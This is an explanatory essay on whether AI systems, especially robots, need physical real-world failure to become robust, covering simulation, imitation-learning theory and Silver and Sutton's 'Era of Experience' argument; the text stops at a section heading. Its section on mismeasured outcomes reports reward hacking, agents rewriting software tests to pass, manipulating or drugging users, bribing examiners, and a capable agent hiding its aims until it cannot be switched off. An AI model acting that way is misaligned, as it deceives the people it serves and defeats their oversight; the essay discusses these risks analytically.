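# Does robust AI need to learn from real-world failure? Training in simulation and in the physical world

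## The question and the terms it needs

Robots, self-driving cars and software agents are AI systems that act by choosing movements or commands. Their developers can train them on recordings of people doing the task, or let them practise in a computer simulation or in the physical world, where mistakes can damage property and injure people. Researchers disagree about how much of each kind of training a system needs to be reliable. One view is that an AI system becomes robust only after it has failed in the real world and learned from the failure.

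This view combines three claims that people often treat as one. The feedback claim is that a robust system must receive consequential feedback, which is information about the results of its own actions, whether in a simulation or in the world. The failure claim is that this feedback must include failures. The physical claim is that the failures must happen in the physical world. Anyone who accepts the physical claim must accept the other two, but a researcher can believe that a robot must learn from its own mistakes and also believe that simulated mistakes are enough.

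### A robot arm and a mug

Hanging a mug on a rack is a common test for robot arms, and it can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The arm has to pick the mug up, turn it and slide the handle over a peg. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the handle clears the peg at the correct orientation and the mug is still hanging after the gripper lets go.

The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement, and it is usually a neural network. The policy in *Real2Sem2Real* takes one 224-by-224-pixel colour camera image and the gripper's position, orientation and opening width. It outputs the next ten actions, at a rate of ten a second. It belongs to a family of networks called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A rollout is one attempt by a policy, from the start to success or failure.

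Imitation learning is one way to obtain such a policy. For *X-Imitator* (2026), an operator steered a physical arm by hand through 50 demonstrations of hanging a mug. Training then adjusts the network until its output in each recorded situation matches the operator's action. Training gives the network no information about whether its own movements would hang the mug. Only later testing shows this, and for this task each policy was tested in 20 rollouts.

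In reinforcement learning the policy acts during training. After its actions it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) applies this method to the first half of the mug task, grasping the handle and lifting. Its reward guides the gripper towards the handle, into line with it and into closing at the right moment. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of training in simulation, define the learner's goal as the policy with the highest expected return:

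J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many rollouts.

Somebody or something has to measure the reward. A simulator stores the exact position of each object, so a few lines of code can calculate the reward, but a physical workshop has no such record. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a physical robot arm learns to set a mug on a plate. The set-up could not track the objects automatically, so a person entered the reward on a keyboard while the robot trained.

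A simulator is a program that computes what would follow from an action. It approximates both how the scene would change and what the robot's sensors would then register. In most robot simulators, engineers write the physics themselves, including the weight of the mug and the friction of its glaze. A world model instead learns from data to predict what comes next, given the present state and a possible action. Developers can use a world model as the simulator in which a policy practises. In either case, the prediction differs somewhat from reality, and the sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to a physical machine.

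Hanging mugs remains hard for machines. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with both simulated and physical tasks. In July 2026, ten policies each made ten attempts at hanging mugs on its physical two-armed robot, and none succeeded once. Expert human operators steering the same kind of robot succeeded every time, so the hardware can do the task. Newer systems, in which a language model steers the robot by writing short programs, do somewhat better in simulation. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across RoboDojo's simulated tasks, but only 7 successes in 30 attempts on the mug task. The same system succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on another simulated benchmark, where the task is to hang a single mug. The agent in *ReWeave* (2026) failed all ten attempts at the RoboDojo version.

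### Robustness

Robustness is performance under stated changes of conditions. For example, a policy that can hang a particular white mug on a particular rack may fail when the lamp above them moves. To test robustness, an evaluator measures J(π), in the notation above, under the training conditions, then changes one or more conditions and measures it again. The evaluator must state what changed, because no policy maintains its performance under every possible change.

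RoboDojo shows why a single success rate is not enough to measure robustness. For twelve simulated tasks, including mug hanging, Chen and colleagues ran half of the attempts in a standard scene and half in scenes with different backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Two of the policies scored almost the same in the standard scene, 21.98 and 21.25 out of 100, with credit given for partly finished tasks. In the changed scenes, the first scored 1.57 and the second 6.98. The second policy was therefore more robust to visual change, though both did badly. These scores don't measure how either policy would handle a worn gripper or a heavier mug, which would need separate tests.

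### Four cases that separate the claims

If a system succeeds without some ingredient in its training, that is evidence that the ingredient isn't necessary. Success with the ingredient is much weaker evidence that it is necessary, because the system might have succeeded without it. The following cases differ in which ingredients the training included.

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game but no human games. It started from random play, and its only reward came at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In nine hours it played 44 million games. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its training provided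 a great deal of consequential feedback and many failures, because in self-play every win for one side is a loss for the other, but none of the failures was physical. AlphaZero also passed a test of robustness in the sense defined above, since it still beat Stockfish when the games began from each of the twelve most popular human openings. But a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning.

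The chess result shows that the physical claim is not true of all AI systems. It is limited evidence about robots, because the chess simulator was exact. The rules of chess fully specify the game, but nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern a mug handle scraping along a peg.

Airline pilots are closer to the robot's situation because they too have to perform in a physical world that their simulators only approximate. They rehearse engine failures and stalls in flight simulators because the same exercises in an aircraft can kill the crew. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), a 1980 rule change lets airlines use simulators for up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking, depending on the simulator's quality.

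However, the rules do not treat simulated practice as a full replacement for flying. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers pilots who want a licence for a particular type of powered-lift, an aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. These pilots may take the entire practical test in a high-grade simulator if they already have 500 hours of flight time in that type. Applicants without the required experience must perform some tasks, including a normal take-off, in a real aircraft. The regulator therefore requires physical experience but not physical failure. The physical claim is stronger than the claim that a learner needs some contact with reality, so evidence for the weaker claim does not establish it.

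In the next case, the failures are physical, but the learner gets no feedback on its own actions. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) teaches robots to recover from mistakes that people stage. A person arranges the objects as a failed attempt would have left them, then records the repair from their own viewpoint. For the mug, the person would film their hand freeing a handle caught beside the peg. The researchers add a smaller set of recoveries in which an operator steers the robot. The network learns when to make a correction and how large it should be from the human recordings, and learns the movements that carry it out from the robot recordings. *RaC* (2025) similarly treats recovery as another skill to learn from human demonstrations and leaves the method of imitation learning unchanged.

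In the training that Ge and colleagues describe, the policy learns from failures that other people set up and corrected, without attempting anything itself. Failures in the training data differ from feedback on one's own failures, although debates about "learning from failure" often treat them as the same. If copying recoveries makes a policy as robust as practice does, the feedback claim is false for tasks of that kind.

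The last case contains all three ingredients. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), two software agents built on language models developed programs for a physical two-armed robot. One agent chose what to try next. The other wrote the program, ran it on the robot, worked out why it had failed and revised it. Both kept notes on what had worked and what had not. Across eight tasks, including folding a towel and stacking five blocks, an average of 91.1% of the attempts recorded during development succeeded. The improvement was in the programs and the notes, since the language models did not change.

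The finished programs run without the language models, but they still use live camera images to adjust the arm as it moves. This feedback corrects a movement within a single rollout and does not change the policy. The feedback claim concerns information that changes the policy between rollouts. A system can have one kind of feedback without the other; for example, a policy trained purely by imitation also reacts to its camera.

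### What "necessary" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from three senses of the word "necessary". Physical failure might be necessary in principle, so that no other source of data, however large, could replace it. It might be necessary given the data that exist, because today's recordings and simulators lack information that failure supplies. Or it might be necessary only in a practical sense, because the alternatives would work but take more resources.

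An experiment by Gao and colleagues helps to tell these apart. Their system had to push the two prongs of a charger into a power strip. It could find the charger, grip it and carry it to the strip, but it completed the task in only 9 of 30 attempts. Earlier attempts had shown, among other things, that a charger tilted by three degrees or more never went in and that the gripper had to hold on until the plug was fully seated. With about a page of such advice, the system succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts. Neither the camera images nor the written instructions contained these facts, so with the information at hand somebody had to try and fail to discover them. In principle, an engineer who knew the shape of the socket and the laws of contact could have calculated how much tilt it tolerates. All the attempts took place in a simulator, and later runs could use the advice without repeating the failures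 behind it.

Theorists who hold that a system must act in order to learn about cause and effect usually mean that action is necessary in principle. Roboticists who favour practice on hardware more often mean that it is necessary with existing data and simulators. Chen and colleagues also test on physical robots for the typical reason that simulation cannot fully capture contact, motor errors or sensor noise. Defenders of simulation usually deny that physical failure is necessary in principle, and they base their case on cost. Aljalbout and colleagues concede that a perfect simulator is out of reach, but add that a policy can work on a real robot without one if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. These positions are surprisingly compatible, since practice on hardware could be unnecessary in principle but still necessary with the simulators of 2026.

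The route that needs the fewest resources depends on the task, but the general trade-offs are well known. Most of the entries below follow the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues.

| | Simulated training | Physical training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computers, and the labour of modelling the scene | Robots, repairs and the time of human operators |
| Speed | Thousands of robots in parallel, often faster than real time | Real time, one attempt per robot |
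| Fidelity | Approximate, and weak on contact, soft materials and sensor noise | Exact for the robot and room in use, including wear |
| Resets | Automatic and exact, even to arrangements that no person could reproduce | Usually a person puts the objects back |
| Harm | None outside the computer | Possible damage to the robot, its surroundings and people |

Simulation's speed advantage shrinks when the simulator has to draw realistic camera images. RoboDojo's simulation ran at 64 steps a second in total on eight graphics cards with a large policy in control, while the same team records a single physical robot at 25 frames a second. Physical testing can also be fairly quick when it is well organized. Chen and colleagues completed 180 physical attempts in 202 minutes, including resets, and ten attempts at hanging mugs took about nine minutes.

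Harm is harder to reduce through good organization. One policy in those tests moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or step in. In a simulator, it would only have received a low score. A person can reset a physical test by putting a dropped mug back on the table, but can't undo an injury or restore a destroyed robot that way.

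## The argument that AI must learn from the results of its own actions

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known recent argument that AI must learn from the results of its own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They divide recent AI history into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned by trial and error in games with a clear score. In the era of human data, developers trained large language models to predict how human writing continues, which gave the models a very wide range of skills. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to belong to agents that act, observe the results and keep learning for as long as they run.

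Their main conclusion is that imitation can make a system competent but probably can't raise its abilities above those of people in many important fields. They also argue, more briefly, that continued learning could make AI more robust. A system that no longer learns may not detect that its hardware has broken or that society has changed, they say, while an agent that keeps learning could adapt.

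### The steps of the argument

When developers train a language model on human feedback, an expert typically rates an answer as good or bad without seeing what happens when someone follows it. If the answer is health advice, nobody checks whether the patient got better. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They add that developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will.

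Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained to match human answers inherits human errors. Such a system would have explained physical events by spirits if built 5,000 years ago, and by Newton's laws if built 300 years ago. People moved past each set of ideas by testing it against the world. Without similar tests, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The training rules show where the difference lies. In their simplest forms, they change a policy's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

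Imitation learning: Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a\* | s)

Reinforcement learning: Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a\* is the demonstrator's action, and a is the policy's own action. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes a more likely in situation s. R is the return that followed the action, and b is the average return in that situation. The imitation rule contains no R, so it reinforces a demonstrator's mistake as strongly as a good move. The reinforcement rule makes an action less likely when its return was below average.

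The agent's own actions also produce new data, which become more demanding as the agent improves. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent improving this way would soon outpace any fixed method of producing artificial data.

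An agent that learns from its own actions should get a reward that measures what those actions caused, which Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. A fitness assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results. A person's opinion can also be grounded if it reports a consequence, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than what an expert thinks after only reading the recipe.

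This argument clearly supports the feedback claim, but it supports the failure claim only in a weak form. If every attempt earned the same return, R − b would be zero and the policy would learn nothing, so some results must be worse than others. Two successes of different quality would be enough. One of the paper's own examples counts against the physical claim, because Silver and Sutton accept measurements from a materials simulator as a grounded reward for an agent designing stronger materials. They still want agents to act in the real world eventually, because the simulators of the games era covered only closed problems with precisely defined scores.

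### Two companies built on the argument

Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies, and their plans differ on how much real-world experience a learner needs. Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round in Europe. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without imitation or training on human data. This plan goes further than the 2025 paper, which proposed combining the breadth of human data with an agent's own discoveries. The investors' description also suggests that the world will be simulated, at least at first.

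Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed base their reasons on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Every model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it encounters. For example, Sutton says that a simulation will get the wear in a robot's motors wrong.

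The interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that their engineers must have compared the simulator with real driving and corrected the simulator several times. He would like the agent to make those corrections itself, and he accepts training in simulation if the agent has learned the simulator from its own experience.

This is a stronger argument for contact with reality than anything in the 2025 paper, but it does not show that AI must learn in the physical world. Sutton says the kind of agent he wants could operate entirely on the internet, for example by learning to route data. He thinks a system must learn in the environment where it will work, which for some systems is a computer network.

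Language models also face a technical obstacle to learning this way. A typical model's weights, its adjustable numbers, stay fixed after release. If developers update them on one user's data as it arrives, the model loses much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed describes how Cursor, a coding tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding new random units to the network. He calls forgetting "totally curable" but hopes to develop the cure over the next couple of years. For now, evidence for the argument has to come from other systems.

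### Consequences without a physical world

The clearest successes come from mathematics and programming. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that allows a program, called a proof checker, to verify every step. AlphaProof proposed steps and the checker accepted or rejected them. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof used this feedback to become the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Similarly, a programming agent can run its code and check whether it passes a set of tests. Language models first learned to program and use tools largely from human examples, but developers have since trained them more and more on the results of running the code.

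A rejected proof, like a lost game for AlphaZero, is a real failure that uses only computing time, so these cases also count against the claim that AI must learn from physical failure, at least for this kind of work. They are weaker evidence that feedback is necessary, since AlphaProof also had 100,000 human proofs. Removing the human data gives a better test of what feedback can do alone. Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It reached a rating above 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the earlier AlphaGo, which had started from human games. The programs also differed in network design, so the absence of human games explains only part of the gain.

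Sutton himself draws limited conclusions from these cases. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he notes that games and proof systems, unlike a robot's surroundings, have exact rules. He thinks researchers have yet to show an agent that learns its own model of the world and then plans with it.

### What imitation and reports can supply

Language models are the main evidence against the claim that AI must learn from the results of its own actions. They learned to write poetry, solve physics problems and discuss medical symptoms largely by predicting human text. Silver and Sutton grant that human data brought an "unprecedented breadth" of behaviour, far wider than reinforcement learning had achieved in games. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), went further in April 2025. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*,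 he judged that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from predicting human text. AI therefore doesn't seem to need feedback from its own actions to become competent across a wide range of tasks.

Imitation also makes later reinforcement learning possible. A policy that typed characters at random would almost never produce a program that passed a test. Every return would be zero, so R − b would be zero too, and the policy would not improve. Training on human text gets a model to succeed on some attempts, and rewards can then separate better attempts from worse ones. Silver and Sutton make the related point that human data reduced the need for exploration.

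Language suits imitation unusually well because what a model observes and what it outputs are the same kind of thing. As Byrnes explains, a model that sees the letter "a" come next in a text learns to output "a" in that position. By contrast, a child watching someone walk sees a moving body but needs commands for its own muscles. Sutton makes the same point about speech. People can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can specify the muscle movements that pronounce the word. Javed adds that copying Sutton's mouth movements exactly would probably produce a different sound, because their mouths differ.

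The comparison with children applies only partly to robots. When an operator steers a robot arm through a task, the recording contains the right commands for that arm. Robots can therefore have the kind of supervision that Sutton finds missing in animals, but operators have to produce it, and no internet-scale collection of it exists. An imitating robot may also drift into situations that no recording covers, where its errors compound.

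Human data also contain more about consequences than the word "prejudgement" suggests. Laboratory reports, accident investigations and programmers' complaints about crashes describe what happened after somebody acted. People use such records all the time. Most people have never touched a fallen power line, but they know not to. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers in the Sequoia Capital podcast, made this objection to Sutton, saying that school gives a child the results of thousands of years of other people's experience. Sutton agreed that learning from others is extremely important, but he regards it as an addition to a more basic ability that animals also have. Javed would treat exposure to human culture as part of an agent's experience.

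The history of physics, which Silver and Sutton use to show the limits of imitation, fits this reply. Somebody had to run the experiments that overturned Newton's physics, but a student today can learn the result from a book. The page of advice in Gao and colleagues' charger experiment worked the same way. A limit on the tilt of a plug is easy to write down because it applies to every robot that uses the same charger and socket, but someone has to measure how far a worn gripper slips on that particular machine.

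### When the measured outcome is the wrong one

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly from experience, but he objects that a grounded reward measures only something close to what the user wants. A capable agent may find ways to raise the measurement that the user would hate. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it already happens in simple systems. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the course. A program that earns reward for passing software tests can sometimes replace the tests with ones that always pass.

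Byrnes applies this to the paper's examples. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, an agent could drug the user. An agent with five years to maximize a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner.

Silver and Sutton foresaw part of this problem and proposed a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a combination of measured signals, such as heart rate and sleep. At the upper level, a neural network adjusts that combination based on how satisfied the user says they are. An agent told to make paperclips would then get a different reward once people showed concern, before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and admit that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

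Byrnes replies that satisfaction is one more measurement, which an agent could raise by pressuring or manipulating the user. He also doubts that choosing among signals helps if a powerful agent would pursue every available combination harmfully. His deeper worry is that correction by trial and error might fail. Developers now train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and try again, but a sufficiently good planner would expect this and might hide its aims until nobody could switch it off. Byrnes considers giving agents only short-term goals, such as improving fitness over the next hour. That might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

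The first part of this objection has better support than the second. Racing boats and falsified tests show that a measured outcome can differ from the intended one. Examples from simple games can't settle whether correction will eventually fail, because that depends on how well future agents plan and what their training leads them to pursue. But even the first part matters for robustness, because feedback makes a system reliable at whatever the feedback measures. A robot rewarded only for keeping a mug on its rack has no reason to avoid chipping it. The two-level reward also relies on learning from failure, since users have to notice a bad result before they can correct it, so it offers no protection against a first mistake that nobody can undo.

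### Tasks whose outcomes are hard to check

If learning from outcomes matters as much as Silver and Sutton think, AI should improve fastest where outcomes are easy to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between performance on such verifiable tasks and performance on open-ended ones. A November 2026 study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests the same gap, according to press coverage summarized in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

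For the experiment behind the "chasm", reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model credit and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both AI-written papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. However, a repeat of one task with a different model reproduced nearly all the same weaknesses.

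A task's length and messiness alone don't explain the result. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The task had many steps, but its outcome was clear because the app would either appear in the store or not.

The research agents also had information about their failures. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later named and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, and they kept to the same unpromising approach. The experiment shows that a system can receive accurate feedback on its failures and use it poorly. It doesn't test whether training on such reviews would help, because the feedback arrived during a single task and did not change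 the model's weights.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that progress isn't confined to verifiable tasks, because verifiability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Another benchmark compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with experts' ratings, and Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend holds. He allows that conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. His figures don't refute the METR results, since models can improve quickly on both kinds of task while a gap between them remains. They do count against the idea that a system can improve only where a computer checks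 each answer.

The main difficulty for Silver and Sutton's programme is obtaining the outcomes. AlphaProof could produce a hundred million proofs because checking each one took little computation. An agent that tried to reduce global warming, another of their examples, would have only one atmosphere to measure, and thousands of other causes would affect the measurements. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial cannot be hurried, and they suggest that such delays may slow the pace at which AI improves itself. Hanging a mug on a rack is a much easier case, because a camera or a person can see within seconds whether it stayed there.

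## What can be learned by watching alone

A policy trained only on demonstrations can match the expert almost perfectly on the recordings and still fail when it controls the robot. The recordings contain only situations that the expert's actions led to. The policy's own actions now determine what the camera records next, and one poor movement can produce a scene that isn't in any recording. If the expert never caught the mug's handle under the peg, the data contain no example of freeing it. The policy's next movement is then likely to be worse and take it further from anything it was trained on, a problem researchers call compounding error.

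### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes T steps, and that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

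extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the task length, T. If the policy has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. A longer task therefore gives the policy more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose when it does.

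If a task has 100 steps and errors are spread evenly at a rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5%. An error ruins about half the rollout on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. The worst case is a loss of 100² × 0.001 = 10 steps, which occurs when all the errors fall on the first step, because the policy then loses all 100 steps in one rollout out of ten. For a task of 1,000 steps with the same error rate, the bound is 1,000 steps, so the theorem no longer rules out losing the whole task.

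Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts with ordinary imitation. The policy then performs the task itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the policy on everything and repeat the process. A policy that has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself satisfies a better bound:

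extra cost ≤ uTε

Here u is the largest number of steps that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1, and the bound for the 100-step task is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps, compared with 10 before.

This comparison assumes the same error rate in both cases, although a policy may well make more errors in the messier situations it reaches by itself. It also assumes that the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes, but no expert can hang a mug that has smashed on the floor. For such mistakes u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in some tasks no algorithm avoids this quadratic growth, even if it can act and consult the expert during training. DAgger's proven advantage is therefore limited to mistakes that someone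 can repair.

DAgger supports part of the feedback claim, because its extra data come from situations that the learner's own actions produced. But it needs no reward, since the expert supplies the right action, and the learner's mistakes don't have to happen in the physical world. Ross and colleagues tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert. Developers of physical robots also train them on human corrections, as in a method called RECAP.

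### When the length of the task stops mattering

A per-step error rate leaves out how the errors are spread over the rollouts. A rate of 0.001 in a 100-step task could mean that one rollout in ten has a single wrong step, or that one in a thousand has every step wrong. In the first case, a tenth of the rollouts might be lost, for an average of up to 10 steps lost per rollout. In the second, the average is 0.1.

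Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, build on this difference. They bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a rollout. Until the first departure, the policy and the expert take the same actions and so meet the same situations. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and error measured on the recordings carries over to the policy's own rollouts. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

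extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the cost grows in proportion to T, but not to its square.

The result has three conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The same network must choose the action at every step, and one of the candidate policies must reproduce the expert exactly. Language models meet the first two conditions, which may partly explain why imitation has worked so well for text. Foster and colleagues show that under all three conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better on every problem.

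Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained imitators for a simulated walking figure and for the Atari game Beamrider, and lengthening the task did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert. When the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, however, longer sequences made the imitator worse. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

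Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A passive learner has to learn that rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. In another, a learner can find the right policy only by exploring a situation that the expert never visits. They admit these examples are somewhat contrived.

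### Why robot movements are harder to copy than words

A policy can pick exactly the same word or chess move as an expert. But a robot's actions are usually numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the expert's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n observations reduce the average error to about 1/n, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. A proof that counts exact matches is therefore no use here, and the robot's success depends on whether tiny deviations shrink or grow.

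When a policy learns only by watching an expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks with a simple expert, whose responses are smooth and predictable, and a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. Even in these tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's recordings can have an error that grows like 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. If the system is unstable, the factor can be 2^T, or about a thousand after ten steps, and no method that only watches the expert can avoid this growth.

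A simplified version of their proof shows what the recordings lack. Let x be a robot's deviation from its intended path and u its corrective action, and suppose that

next x = 1.1x + u or next x = −1.1x + u

The learner does not know which equation describes its robot, and recordings of an expert who stays exactly on the path fit both, because x is always zero. If the policy chooses u = −1.1x, the first robot returns to the path immediately, but the second robot's deviation more than doubles at every step. Any other fixed multiple of x also leaves at least one of the two robots drifting away. A single trial with no correction would be enough to identify the robot, because the deviation changes sign in only one of them.

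A learner can get the missing information about the consequences of its actions without physical failure. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew how the system responds could avoid the problem, so an accurate simulator would be enough in principle. Better demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the ideal path and the expert steers back from deviations. The recoveries that Ge and colleagues staged for their robots serve a similar purpose.

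The form of the policy also matters. In simulations of one of the difficult systems, ordinary imitation got worse at controlling the system as training went on, even though its error on recorded data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system was stable and random errors did not build up. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in error. Robot developers already use this technique, called action chunking, and the mug-hanging policy described earlier outputs ten actions at once.

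These are worst cases, and imitation works better in many continuous tasks. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, but its imitators did not get worse as the walk got longer.

### Copying the wrong cause

More information can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two policies learn from the same drives, one with the dashboard visible and one with it covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings. On the road, the policy that can't see the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the one that can see it brakes only when the light is already on.

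The brake light predicts braking well in the recordings because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. When the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking. Testing on further recordings would not expose the fault, because the light predicts braking there too.

De Haan and colleagues cite results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two driving policies, only one of which received a record of the car's recent path. That policy predicted the expert's actions better on unseen recordings. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the other policy's distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other, although the numbers varied widely.

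Their remedy is to experiment in the simulator. Each of a policy's n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to work with any selection of its inputs hidden, then tried different selections in the simulator and used the total reward of each rollout to estimate which inputs to keep. On two simulated control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of rollouts. On one of the tasks, a rival method that also practised in the simulator needed about 1,500 rollouts to do as well.

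The experiment is evidence that a small amount of feedback can correct a fault that passive data hide. It doesn't show that feedback is necessary, because an engineer who knew to cover the dashboard light could fix the fault that way. But knowing what to cover is difficult. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related faults in newer systems, including policies that repeat their own previous action and robot models that respond to the camera's viewpoint but ignore the instruction. Researchers have found a separate fix for each, but nobody has shown that any of them works for the other faults. The general remedy is to keep consulting an expert, as DAgger does, but that is expensive.

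### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

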